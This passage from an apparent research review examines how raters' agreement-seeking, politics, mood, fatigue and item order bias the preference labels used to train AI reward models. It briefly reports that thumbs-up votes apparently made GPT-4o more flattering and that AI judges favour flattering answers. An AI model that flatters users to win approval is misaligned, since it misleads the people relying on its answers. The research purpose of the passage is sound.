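| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 | 14.5 | 3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 | 14.2 | 23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 | 4.1 | −2.3 |

In the remaining pairs, the two answers agreed with the user equally. Without those pairs, raters chose the answer that agreed more with the user about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. These figures don't adjust for other differences between the answers, so they aren't directly comparable with the 56% from the earlier regression, but the preference for agreement appears similarly modest.

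In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, raters preferred agreement more strongly when the user made a valid factual claim than when the user made an invalid moral one. This suggests that raters were partly rewarding answers for being right. In Chatbot Arena, by contrast, visitors strongly preferred agreement even when the grader judged the user's moral or interpersonal claim to be invalid. The estimates for single categories are less certain, since some may rest on little more than 100 pairs. Chatbot Arena also usually compares two different models, so the more agreeable answer may have won because it came from a better model.

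### Separating the user's view from the rater's own

Visitors to Chatbot Arena judge answers to their own questions, so the user's view is also the rater's, whereas the crowdworkers for HH-RLHF were playing the part of a user. When a claim had serious consequences, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points among the visitors but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points among the crowdworkers. People may want more support with their own problems and judge advice for someone else more carefully.

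Other studies also find that people like responses that support their own views. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people clearly prefer AI that validates them unconditionally. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people trusted a chatbot that reinforced their opinion more than one that opposed it, with average scores of 5.17 and 4.56. But a balanced chatbot scored higher still, at 5.49, so people valued more than agreement.

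A simple explanation based on self-interest doesn't fit the Community Alignment dataset. According to *PLURAL* (2026), its raters wrote some of the prompts themselves, on "something important to you or that represents your values", yet the dataset shows almost no preference for answers that agree with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people may judge differently when a task asks explicitly about values than when it asks which model is better. The four answers that raters saw may also have differed little in how much they agreed with the user, since most pairs were ties.

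*ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. Preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language than rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. For example, a rater can prefer a kind answer to a student who believes in learning styles without sharing that belief.

A controlled test found no sign that raters prefer agreement with someone else's opinion. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For each question, they rewrote an answer to produce two versions that differed mainly in how much they agreed with and flattered the user. The majority of three raters chose the flattering version about half the time, while AI judges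 chose it 75 to 85% of the time.

With 100 questions, the margin of error for the human result is about 10 percentage points, so the result is compatible with a true preference of 56%. An even split could also result from strong opposing preferences. If half the raters despise modern art and half love it, each half may favour the answer that matches its own view, and the average will still be 50%. To test for this, researchers would have to record the rater's opinion as well as the user's, and compare cases where the two differ.

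### Raters' politics and their labels

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recorded raters' political views. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers that a model without safety filters gave to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers on five qualities. Conservatives rated the answers 27.9% higher than liberals did for sensitivity and 27% higher for emotional awareness. The researchers found no reliable difference by political view in ratings of toxicity, stereotyping or helpfulness.

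The percentages probably refer to the odds of giving a higher rating, which is what this kind of regression estimates. If so, 27% is about 0.24 in log-odds. But conservatives may have rated every answer higher on those two qualities by the same amount, which would not affect their choices between two answers. There was also no clear difference for helpfulness, the quality closest to what many preference labels are meant to record.

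Ali and colleagues then trained separate models on each group's ratings, using a method that learns from pairs of answers. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. This suggests that politics affected which answers raters favoured as well as how generously they scored. The evidence isn't conclusive, because when pairs are assembled from separate ratings, a group's general tendency to score higher or lower can still affect the results.

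Raters with the same politics also disagreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement about toxicity was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. A rater's politics is therefore a weak predictor of how that person will label a particular answer, even when the group averages differ.

*Hope vs. Hate* (2025) found a similar pattern in labels on comments about LGBTQ+ news. Raters with different political affiliations labelled the comments differently, and models trained on each group's labels reproduced some of the difference. The models agreed with one another more than the groups of raters did, so training seems to have reduced the disagreement. The raters sorted comments into categories and did not state preferences between answers.

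Politics can also affect judgments of fact. In the experiment reported in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), people rated politically neutral headlines as the most accurate, then those favouring their own side, then those favouring the other side. A rater with strong political views may similarly doubt an answer whose conclusion suits the other party, even if its facts are correct.

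Raters may have political beliefs about the system too. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning of two fact-checking chatbots, and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Stanford's business school describes research in which more than 10,000 Americans judged the political slant of answers from 24 models. They saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of 30 questions. People can agree that an answer leans left but differ in their preferences because they disagree about whether that makes it worse.

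Balancing a pool of raters by age, gender and ethnicity doesn't guarantee political balance. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* acknowledges that the balanced subsets of Community Alignment do not account for political leaning or education, which may matter more than age for a question about gun laws.

### Legitimate diversity or contamination

Ali and colleagues use an experiment on toxicity to support the view that developers should treat raters' beliefs as legitimate diversity and preserve their disagreements. Training on every rating reduced the models' toxicity scores by 0.242, compared with 0.229 for training on the average rating and 0.158 for training on the majority verdict for each answer. Like majority voting, averaging replaces several ratings with one, but it keeps more information about how strongly people felt. Because averaging worked almost as well as keeping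 every rating, the experiment is better evidence against majority voting than for the claim that every disagreement is meaningful.

The argument from diversity is weak for factual questions, because a false belief, such as the belief in learning styles, stays false however many raters share it. Diversity is still useful because raters know different things, and developers can use their disagreements to find claims to check. Experts also disagree on some factual questions, and rewarding only one side would teach a model more certainty than the evidence supports.

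The argument is much stronger for questions of value. Evidence alone can't settle whether an adult child should give up a career to care for a parent, and a rater who puts family first has not made an error. But even a sincerely held value biases the label if the task is to judge on the user's behalf, as when a vegetarian rater gives a good roast beef recipe a lower rating.

Many questions mix facts and values. Two raters may both reject an answer that supports building a new nuclear power station, one because they wrongly believe that nuclear power causes more deaths than coal, and the other because they think it wrong to leave waste for later generations. A developer could show both raters the accident and pollution figures and ask them to judge again. If only the first rater switches, that rater's original label depended on a factual mistake. The test is imperfect, since people sometimes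 reject good evidence, but it separates the two cases better than a record of each rater's political party would.

Even legitimate differences between raters cause problems when a developer trains a single reward model on everyone's labels. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A 80% of the time, and the other 40% prefer answer B 80% of the time. Overall, raters choose A 56% of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56). The reward model learns a weak preference for A, with a score difference of 0.24, although neither group has a weak preference. If the developer hires the two groups in the opposite proportions, the model learns an equally weak preference for B.

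## What records of annotation work show

Records of annotation work show that people often change their labels when they see the same item again, and that labels vary with the time of day and the item labelled just before. A rater's beliefs usually last from one day to the next, so they can't explain why the same person judges the same thing differently on different days. But few of these records include the rater's mood, and most come from tasks other than choosing between AI answers.

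### Labels by hour and day

Some of the largest records come from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which pays people to judge how well web pages answer a query. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) describes a fall in one of Bing's quality scores in April 2021. The Bing team calculated the score every day from tens of thousands of labels, and it usually moved by about 0.1 points. This time it fell by nearly 1.5 points almost overnight. The unusual labels were made over a few days, mostly by judges in a small number of countries. The judging system and the workload had not changed, and the team knew of no change to the search results that could explain the fall. When the team collected new labels, the score returned to normal.

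A major religious festival started as the score fell, and the biggest changes were mostly in countries where many people observe it. Thomas and colleagues suggest that some judges were tired or hungry, since a festival can bring fasting, ceremonies and holidays. But they did not interview the judges, and they say they will never know the true cause. The festival might also have changed which judges were working or how long they spent on each page. The new labels suggest that the pages had not become worse. Whatever changed affected many judges at once, so averaging tens of thousands of labels did not remove its effect.

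The same team also compared several hundred thousand labels by the hour when judges gave them. Judges gave each page one of five grades, from "bad" to "perfect", which the researchers converted to scores from 0 to 100. Average scores ranged from 3.8 points below the overall mean in the early hours of the morning to 2.7 points above it during the day. One grade is worth 25 points, so the 6.5-point gap is equivalent to about one label in four moving up a grade.

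The analysis allowed for some judges being stricter than others, so strict judges working at night don't fully explain the pattern. Microsoft trained and audited the judges and paid them by the hour, which gave them little reason to rush. Thomas and colleagues expect larger effects among workers with less training and more incentive to work fast.

Mood is a possible explanation for the judges' low scores at night, because other researchers have found that people smile less when awake overnight and that the mood of Twitter posts follows a daily cycle. But nobody measured these judges' moods, and tiredness would explain the low scores just as well. The pages judged at 3 a.m. may also have differed from those judged at noon.

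Scores also changed with the length of a session, rising by about a point for each hour of work. Over the same time, the labels became more alike and judges spent less time on each page. The researchers think that tired judges found it easier to assume that a page was adequate than to check it. But scores rose this way only during the day. Overnight, they fell as people worked longer, so a developer can't correct for fatigue by subtracting a fixed amount per hour.

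All these scores are ratings of single pages, so they include any shift that affects every page alike. If judges rate an old search engine's results at 3 a.m. and a new one's at noon, the timing could help the new engine more than most real improvements would, since those add a few points at most. This can happen by accident, because a team often collects labels for its existing system before it has built the new one.

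Fatigue can also change a rater's pairwise choices if the rater stops checking the answers. Suppose one answer recommends a medicine at the correct dose and the other gives ten times that dose in equally confident prose. A rater who no longer checks the figures loses the main reason to prefer the correct answer, and may choose the wrong one if it is better written.

### Workers who reported their mood

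Qiu, Gadiraju and Bozzon (2020), in *Just the Right Mood for HIT!*, asked 600 crowd workers on Mechanical Turk to choose which of nine pictures best showed their mood. ("HIT" is the platform's name for a small task.) Each worker then did one of four jobs: finding a shop's rating on Google Maps, judging the overall sentiment of a review, typing the letters in a distorted image, or naming the animal in a photograph. Some used an ordinary web form, while others answered questions from a chatbot that was either lively and direct or calm and polite. About 74% of the workers reported a pleasant mood and 23% an unpleasant one.

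Mood was clearly related to accuracy only when workers looked up shop ratings through a chatbot. With the lively chatbot, workers in pleasant moods got 68% of the answers right, compared with 46% for those in unpleasant moods. With the calm chatbot, the figures were 63% and 43%. The researchers' headline result, that work quality was over 20% higher among workers in pleasant moods, describes this job and not the four jobs in general.

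Each of the 12 combinations of job and interface had an average of only about 11 workers in an unpleasant mood. The two statistically significant differences had p-values just above 0.03, so chance could explain at least one of them. The researchers also did not assign moods, because they considered it unethical to put workers in a bad one. Workers reported their mood before they started, so the job can't have caused it, but something else, such as poor sleep, might have made a worker both irritable and inaccurate.

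Qiu, Gadiraju and Bozzon cite two studies from 2019. One found that mood affected how engaged workers were, and the other found that workers in pleasant moods did better at finding information. In the 2020 experiment, workers in pleasant moods reported more engagement on three of the four jobs when they used the lively chatbot. But with the calm chatbot, workers in pleasant moods judged fewer optional reviews than those in unpleasant moods, an average of 7.2 compared with 10.8.

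These results concern effort and accuracy. All four jobs had right answers, and the researchers counted how many each worker got right but didn't analyze the direction of the errors. If judgment is mood-congruent, gloomy workers will call more of the mixed reviews negative and cheerful workers will call more of them positive, yet the two groups could be equally accurate. The researchers published the workers' answers, so someone could check whether mood changed the direction of the errors.

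If a bad mood reduces raters' accuracy, it would make preference labels less reliable without favouring any kind of answer, unless some kinds are harder to judge than others. That would be a milder problem than if a bad mood made raters dislike warm replies.

### Carry-over from one item to the next

A rater in a long session judges each item right after another. Shen, Lapedriza and Picard (2019), in *Unintentional affective priming during labeling may bias labels*, tested whether the emotion in one picture affects the label for the next. They used software to create faces with expressions between those in posed photographs, such as partway from sadness to happiness. Workers rated each face from 1 (extremely negative) to 7 (extremely positive).

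In one experiment, the researchers showed workers the same neutral faces after either two to four happy faces or the same number of sad or angry ones. Priming would be expected to make a neutral face seem happier after happy faces, while using the earlier faces as a standard for comparison would be expected to make it seem sadder. Priming was more common. Depending on the length of the sequence, between 50% and 58% of the neutral faces got a higher average rating after happy faces, and between 31% and 43% got a lower one. But each average came from only about ten ratings, and no single face showed a statistically significant difference. Some faces repeatedly looked happier after unhappy faces.

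Ratings also tended to resemble the rating just before, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.13. Even the highest of these accounts for less than 2% of the variation in ratings. In ordinary shuffled sets, the relationship between a neutral face's rating and the run of happy or unhappy faces before it depended heavily on the order. The researchers tested ten random orders and found a significant correlation in four, always in the direction of priming.

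The experiment doesn't show whether the faces changed how the workers felt. A run of smiling faces might briefly cheer someone up, but a worker who has just clicked 6 three times might click 5 for a neutral face out of habit. The expression on the previous face should be the better predictor of the next rating if feelings were responsible, and the previous rating should be if habit was. Shen and colleagues favour the previous rating, but it had the higher correlation for only two of the three sequence lengths.

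When people label text, giving one label can make them more or less likely to give the same label next. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) reanalysed existing datasets to see whether a worker's previous label predicted the next one after accounting for the correct answer. In one dataset, workers judged which of two events happened first. Like a preference label, this is a choice between two options, although here one option is correct. Among workers who were right at least 60% of the time, giving one answer reduced the log-odds of giving the same answer to the next question by 0.57, which would lower a 50% chance to 36%.

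The workers may have felt that a run of identical answers was unlikely, a belief psychologists call the gambler's fallacy. A preference rater who has chosen the answer on the left four times in a row might start looking for reasons to choose the one on the right. If the labelling page assigns answers to sides at random, this adds random error without favouring either model.

When workers scored translations on a 100-point scale, the effect went the other way. A translation scored slightly higher (by 0.18 standard deviations) after a good translation than after a poor one. Among reliable workers, the effect was about a third as large in the last part of a batch as in the first, possibly because they had settled on how to use the scale. Among workers whose scoring the organisers had rejected for poor quality, the effect was much stronger and did not fade.

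Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the difference only from 0.18 to 0.12, because every worker saw the translations in the same order. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order, which turns the effect into random error that averages out. In preference data, often only one person judges each pair, so there are no other labels for that pair to average with. Random order still helps the reward model, because the model learns from many pairs.

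Bing's records also show that when the first page of a session was graded "bad", later pages were 9% more likely than usual to get the same grade and 14% less likely to get "perfect". The first grade's influence shrank with each new page and disappeared after a little more than ten. Judges also scored pages more highly when they had often seen the same website before, by about half a point each time. If familiarity with a writing style has the same effect, a rater who reads one model's answers every day may come to like its style, even without knowing which model it is. That would be a differential shift, and giving each rater a separate random order would not remove it.

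Thomas and colleagues also tested pairs by showing 1,000 inexperienced judges two copies of a page of search results, one with a normal white background and one with a neon green background that made the text hard to read. When the green page was on the left, 32% of judges preferred it, compared with 21% when it was on the right. The gap is 0.57 in log-odds, or about 0.29 in each direction from the midpoint, which is close to the effect of authorship labels on people who judged literary passages. When experienced judges compared about 5,000 ordinary pairs, the option on the left had an advantage of only about 2%. An effect of that size matters mainly when the two options are nearly equal, as they often are when a developer compares two versions of one model.

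### The same pair three days later

Researchers can measure how stable preference labels are by asking the same people to judge the same pairs again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), one of the few studies to do this with realistic AI answers, examined whether people like answers that draw on what a chatbot remembers about them. Its 87 participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT histories. For each question, they compared two answers from the same model, one written with access to their personal details and one without.

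Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs, or 68%. They did so in 34 of the 46 pairs (73.9%) where they had called that answer "much better" and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better".

The other 32% included changes from a preference to "about the same" as well as reversals. Participants answered "about the same" in 18% of all judgments in the study. Someone who answered at random but gave that many ties would match an earlier preference 41% of the time, rather than 50%. Even the slight preferences were therefore probably more stable than random answers.

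The margin of error on the 68% is about 11 percentage points, and the true uncertainty is greater because only ten people took part. The gap between strong and slight preferences is about 15 points, with a margin of error of 22, so it could be due to chance. A real gap is still plausible, since people should change their minds more easily when they see little difference between the options. The researchers found the slight preferences so unreliable that they trained and tested their model only on the strong ones.

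Ratings were more stable in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), but the task was different and the time between ratings was much shorter. Eight people rated the similarity of pairs of AI answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Each person saw three of the pairs again, at least 12 items later and with the two answers' positions swapped. Every new rating was within one point of the old one.

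| Source | Judgment | Time between judgments | Same answer again |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Which of two answers is better | Three days | 68% (51 of 75) |
| Qiu and colleagues | Overall similarity of two answers, 1 to 5 | Same session | 67% (16 of 24) |
| Qiu and colleagues | Similarity of form, 1 to 5 | Same session | 75% (18 of 24) |
| Qiu and colleagues | Similarity of meaning, 1 to 5 | Same session | 79% (19 of 24) |
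| Research cited by Thomas and colleagues | Relevance of near-identical documents | Varied | 76–85% |

The percentages in the table are not directly comparable, because a similarity rating counted as stable only if it matched exactly on a five-point scale, whereas a preference only had to favour the same answer. Changing a rating from 3 to 4 is a small change in judgment, but switching from one answer to the other reverses the label used to train a reward model.

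People could rate similarity consistently and still disagree with one another. Ratings of meaning changed least when the same person repeated them, yet different people agreed less about meaning than about form. Perhaps each person had a settled idea of what counts as the same meaning. Some may also have remembered their earlier ratings, since each round took only about half an hour.

The time between judgments also affects what repeating a judgment can detect. A rater who is gloomy at the start of a half-hour session will probably still be gloomy at the end, so any effect of that mood will be the same both times and the labels will look stable. After three days the mood may have passed. If agreement is much lower then than within a session, something about the rater or the situation has probably changed. In the research on documents that Thomas and colleagues cite, judges became more likely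 to change a label as time passed for some collections but not others. The original researchers thought judges might have forgotten the guidelines or changed their minds about what was relevant.

Mood could explain why labels change, but so could other things. A rater who sees no difference between two answers will change their choice half the time even in the same mood. People also misread answers and click the wrong button. In the memory study, raters' circumstances may have changed as well. Someone who asked for help with a job interview might have wanted encouragement before it and found it useless three days later. To separate mood from these explanations, researchers would have to record raters' moods on both days and check whether labels changed more often when the mood had changed.

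Stability also doesn't rule out an effect of mood. A contractor who labels every evening after a tiring day job may make the same choice each time because they are always tired. Their labels would pass a repeat test, even though they might have chosen differently after a night's sleep.

### Inconsistent ratings of harm

Ghafouri and colleagues searched public data for cases where the same person had rated the same reply more than once. In PRISM, the dataset of rated conversations, a user wrote "Hello" and the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" One person rated this exchange three times, giving the reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

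The researchers classified 44 such cases. They attributed 57% to the rater having no real preference, as with the greeting, and 32% to a preference the rater formed on the spot, based on whichever considerations came to mind. They attributed only one case to a real attitude that had not yet settled. These are their interpretations of the scores, made without information about the raters' moods. They selected cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the average difference of 35 points doesn't show how much a typical rater varies.

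The researchers also used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. It has no exact repeats, so they looked for prompts that make the same request in different words. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a similar request that mentioned suppressing the automatic shutdown. Across three equivalent pairs, 17% of the differences between a rater's two scores were larger than 30 points. These differences could come from the wording, from a change in the rater between the two prompts, or from both.

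The paper's best-known claim is that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points. The detailed results support a weaker conclusion. The 13.2 points are the difference in average rating between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

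"Inconsistent" also has an unusual meaning here. Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much a person's ratings varied across different prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of that person's ratings. The ratings of someone who carefully distinguishes a mild question about privacy from a plan to stalk someone would also vary within the theme, so the measure cannot separate unstable judgment from careful judgment.

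The researchers simulated panels of five raters to estimate how many verdicts would change. Panels drawn only from the more consistent half of raters gave a different majority verdict than panels drawn from all raters on 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11. Some of these changes may reflect how little raters agreed on borderline prompts.

The more consistent raters also judged prompts to be more harmful overall, so a developer who removes inconsistent raters to reduce random error would end up with a stricter dataset without having decided that stricter is right. Inconsistent raters would also be difficult to screen out in advance, because raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits predicted very little of their inconsistency.

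### Choices that people did not recognise

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when someone switches the answer they chose. The method, called choice blindness, was first used by psychologists with photographs of faces. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. After some of the choices, a new page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. For each person, four of these pages showed the answer they had rejected.

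Participants explicitly objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. In one case, a participant chose the clearer of two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

Some of the 91% who did not object may still have noticed the swap. The page did not show the two answers side by side, so people had to rely on memory. Some may have assumed they had clicked the wrong button, or preferred to finish the job without complaining. 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness, either during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards. Nine people described the swap in the questionnaire even though they had never objected to it. Some written reasons also matched the answer the person had originally chosen, even though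 a different one was on the screen.

Wu's experiment shows that a rater's written reason is a poor check on the label. If people can give a fluent reason for a choice they didn't make, they can probably also give one for a choice influenced by a bad mood or a flattering heading. The experiment does not show that anything changed participants' original labels, because Wu made the swaps after they had chosen.

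The participants' choices matched the original HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time, which suggests that many of the pairs were close. People may find it harder to remember which answer they chose when they had little reason to prefer it. The 56% figure doesn't measure how often people change their minds, because different people made the original choices.

### Thumbs up and down in deployed products

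Chatbot users usually vote on one answer at a time, so anything that shifts their ratings of all answers equally affects their votes, though it would cancel out in a pairwise choice. OpenAI concluded that such votes had probably made GPT-4o more flattering in April 2025, which is evidence that the votes reflect how an answer made the user feel. It is not evidence of an effect of incidental mood, because the flattery itself caused the feeling. That feeling could also make a flattering answer win a pairwise comparison. If the pleasure lasted until the user's next vote, however, it could become an incidental mood and lead the user to give an ordinary answer a thumbs up that it would not otherwise have received.

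Mood is less of a problem when a developer compares two versions of a chatbot at the same time and assigns users to them at random, because each version should get a similar mix of cheerful and irritable users. Mood can distort a comparison between last month's version and this month's, especially if one was in use over a holiday.

Training on the votes creates another difficulty, because a user's mood can affect both the answer they get and their vote on it. People who write about a breakup often get sympathetic answers, while people who ask for a recipe get brisk ones. Suppose the unhappy users approve 60% of answers of any kind and the others approve 70%. The votes would then make sympathy look worse than briskness by 0.44 in log-odds, even if every user liked the two styles equally. A reward model could learn that the gap comes from the users rather than the style only if the data also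 included enough unhappy users who got brisk answers. If each unhappy user had instead chosen between a sympathetic answer and a brisk one, their general displeasure would have counted equally against both.

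## How large the bias in a reward model could be

Nobody has measured how much of a reward model's scoring comes from raters' moods, expectations or beliefs. We can make a rough estimate by taking effects that researchers measured in other settings, converting them to log-odds and estimating how training would carry them into the reward model. Every step needs an assumption, and some could be badly wrong, so the results are better for ruling out extreme claims than for predicting how a particular model will behave.

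In the earlier example of the warm and plain replies to the user who lost a job, suppose this time that raters in an ordinary state of mind choose each reply half the time. The score difference should then be 0.

### From a mood to a percentage

*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* puts the average effect of disgust on moral condemnation at d = 0.11. Multiplying by 1.81, the standard deviation of the logistic distribution used in the Bradley-Terry model, converts this to a shift of 0.20 in log-odds, which would raise the warm reply's chance of being preferred from 50% to 55%.

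This estimate assumes that any mood affects any judgment as much as disgust affects verdicts about wrongdoing. It also assumes that none of the change applies to both replies and cancels out. If three-quarters of it did, the remaining 0.05 would mean that raters chose the warm reply only 51% of the time. The conversion also overstates the effect, because a comparison contains the random error of two judgments and a rating contains the error of one. If those errors are independent and equally large, 0.20 falls to 0.14, or about 53.5%.

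Landy and Goodwin's estimate after correcting for publication bias, −0.01, implies no shift. Lucas's estimate for life satisfaction, d = 0.15, converts to 0.27 in log-odds, which would mean raters chose the warm reply 57% of the time.

Most raters are probably not in a strong mood at any given moment. If we guess that a fifth of the labels come from raters who are, and the rest from raters in an ordinary state, the effect falls from 5 percentage points to 1. The warm reply then wins 51% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.04.

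### From a source label to a percentage

Haverals and Martin found an odds ratio of 1.75 in people, or 0.56 in log-odds, by comparing two opposite sets of labels. A developer uses only one set at a time, so the relevant effect is half the log-odds figure, 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.37).

This estimate applies only if raters know or guess where at least one of the answers came from. Otherwise, the estimate is zero. If they guess right three times out of four and react to a guess as strongly as to a label, half of the effect (0.14) remains.

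Every rater who uses a labelling page sees the same heading, so the heading's effect may not be diluted. With mood, the unaffected four-fifths diluted the effect.

### What the repeated judgments allow

Another approach starts from how often people contradict themselves. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* preferred the same answer after three days in 68% of pairs. Suppose that each rater has a usual choice for every pair and departs from it with probability q, independently each time. The two choices match if the rater departs on neither occasion or on both:

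(1 − q)² + q² = 0.68

The solution is q = 0.2, because 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. One label in five would then differ from the rater's usual choice.

If 73% of raters usually prefer the warm reply, only 64% of the labels will favour it, and the score difference falls from 1 to 0.57. A reward model that correctly predicted every rater's usual choice would match only 80% of the labels. For pairs in which people first called one answer "much better", the same calculation gives a q of 0.15, so such a model would match at most 85% of the labels. The study's reward model reached 72.8% on these pairs.

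The 68% comes from only 75 comparisons, so q could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.31 within the margin of error. The estimate of 0.2 also overestimates how often people switch sides, because some of the 32% were changes to "about the same", not reversals.

Mood is only one of the passing causes that q covers. Suppose mood causes a tenth of the departures, always by switching the label from the plain reply to the warm one. Two labels in a hundred then change, and an even split becomes 52% for the warm reply, a shift of 0.08 in log-odds. Nobody knows whether a tenth is close to the true share. The calculation also leaves out any bias that is present on both occasions.

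### Moods that balance and moods that don't

The direction of the departures matters more than their number. Suppose a rater's state adds 1 to the warm reply's lead on some days and subtracts 1 on others. The table shows the score difference a reward model would learn from a very large number of labels.

| Score difference in an ordinary state | Learned if half the labels come from each kind of day | Learned if 60% come from days that favour warmth |
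|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.80 | −0.63 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.85 |

When the two kinds of day balance, every score difference shrinks towards zero, but a developer can offset much of this by letting the language model respond more strongly to the scores.

In the last column, the scores are flattened and shifted towards the warm reply by almost 0.2. The shift can reverse a close result, so if the plain reply has an ordinary lead of 0.1, the reward model will score the warm one higher. The shift also makes the strong preference in the third row look almost unchanged, because it and the flattening happen to cancel there.

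### The hypothesis about strained raters

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) offer the most detailed proposal for how such a shift could arise. They suggest that raters under sustained strain come to favour answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate the user unconditionally, mirror the user's emotion and stay with it for a long time before turning to practical matters. They call this pattern "survival level emotional authenticity". A worn-down rater would choose the warm reply to the unemployed user, and might like it even better without the suggested sentence for starting the conversation.

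Their reasoning rests partly on the idea that people use their feelings as information, which on its own predicts only a common shift. It also draws on attachment theory, which holds that distressed people seek closeness and safety. This predicts a preference for warm replies, and so a positive b for warmth, which the theories of mood left open. But b could also be negative, because a rater who has read forty messages about bereavement in a day may be sick of consoling phrases.

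Most evidence that the work is stressful comes from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers have reported repeated exposure to violent and abusive material, high volumes and little support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe two ways this stress could affect preference labels. Workers might move between safety labelling and preference ranking, and the effect should then depend on their earlier assignments. Or the preference prompts might themselves concern abuse or self-harm, and labels should then drift within a session as such prompts accumulate. Public sources do not establish that either has happened.

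Their calculation starts from the ordinary chance of choosing the warm reply, p₀. If strained raters give a share f of the labels and strain changes their chance of choosing the warm reply by δ, the average becomes

p = p₀ + f·δ

If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, a 50% preference rises to 53%, and the score difference changes by 0.12. If f is 10% and δ is 10 points, the preference shifts by only 1 point. A 3-point shift from 90% to 93% would change the score difference by 0.39, but strain probably has less influence when one reply is so clearly better.

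Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call these values illustrative, and nobody has measured them in raters. A δ of 15 points equals 0.62 in log-odds, about three times the figure converted from the disgust experiments and more than twice the effect of a source label. If δ were 5 points, the formula would give the same 1-point shift as the earlier estimate for mood.

### Five predictions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions that could count for or against their hypothesis:

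- Raters' preference for unconditional validation rises steadily with the amount of distressing content they have seen.
- The validating style is strongest in models' answers about trauma and loneliness, and weakest in answers to neutral factual questions.
- Models from companies with different raters and working conditions differ most on emotional prompts and least on neutral ones.
- When a user is in distress, affected models offer much more validation than practical redirection.
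- On borderline safety prompts, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models engage supportively where others give a formulaic refusal.

Only the first prediction is about raters, and testing it requires companies' private records. Even with those records, the effect of distressing content could be hard to isolate, because raters who have seen more of it may also have worked longer or handled different tasks.

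The other predictions concern what models write, which has many causes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk compare their hypothesis with the alternative that training makes a model warmer by the same amount on every subject. That alternative is easy to rule out, but theirs is not the only other explanation. A company that told well-rested raters to reward comforting replies to grieving people and brief replies to people asking for the boiling point of water would also produce a model that fits the second prediction. The researchers accept that deliberate design, system prompts or later training could explain such a model.

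A suggested pilot study would examine three successive training stages of Tulu 3, an open model, using 200 prompts and five answers to each. It would test whether the proposed measures of validation are reliable. The three stages do not allow a comparison of strained and unstrained raters, so even a clear result would not establish the cause.

### Raters who share a bad week

Raters with the same employer, the same shifts and the same stream of prompts may be strained at the same time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a formula from survey statistics, the Kish design effect, to show how much information this costs:

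D = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here n is the number of raters in each group and ρ is the correlation between two members of the same group. Dividing the total number of raters by D gives the number of unconnected raters who would be equally informative. With groups of 200 and ρ at 0.1, D is 20.9, so 1,000 raters are as informative as about 48 unconnected ones. If ρ is 0.2, they are as informative as about 25. The formula assumes groups of equal size and one label per rater. Nobody has measured ρ for preference raters.

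Clustering leaves the expected shift f·δ unchanged but makes it harder to detect. For an evenly matched pair, the typical random error in the warm reply's share is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 independent raters and 7.2 points with 48. A shift of 3 points would be barely detectable with 1,000 raters and hidden by random error with 48.

A developer with a single dataset could still get biased labels even if group moods average to zero across the industry. A thousand raters in groups of 200 make only five groups, which is too few for good and bad weeks to balance. The labels could be several points off in one direction, and the reward model would learn the error as if it were a real preference. However, ρ also includes shared instructions and tastes, so a high value would not show that mood was responsible.

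### How training can enlarge a small shift

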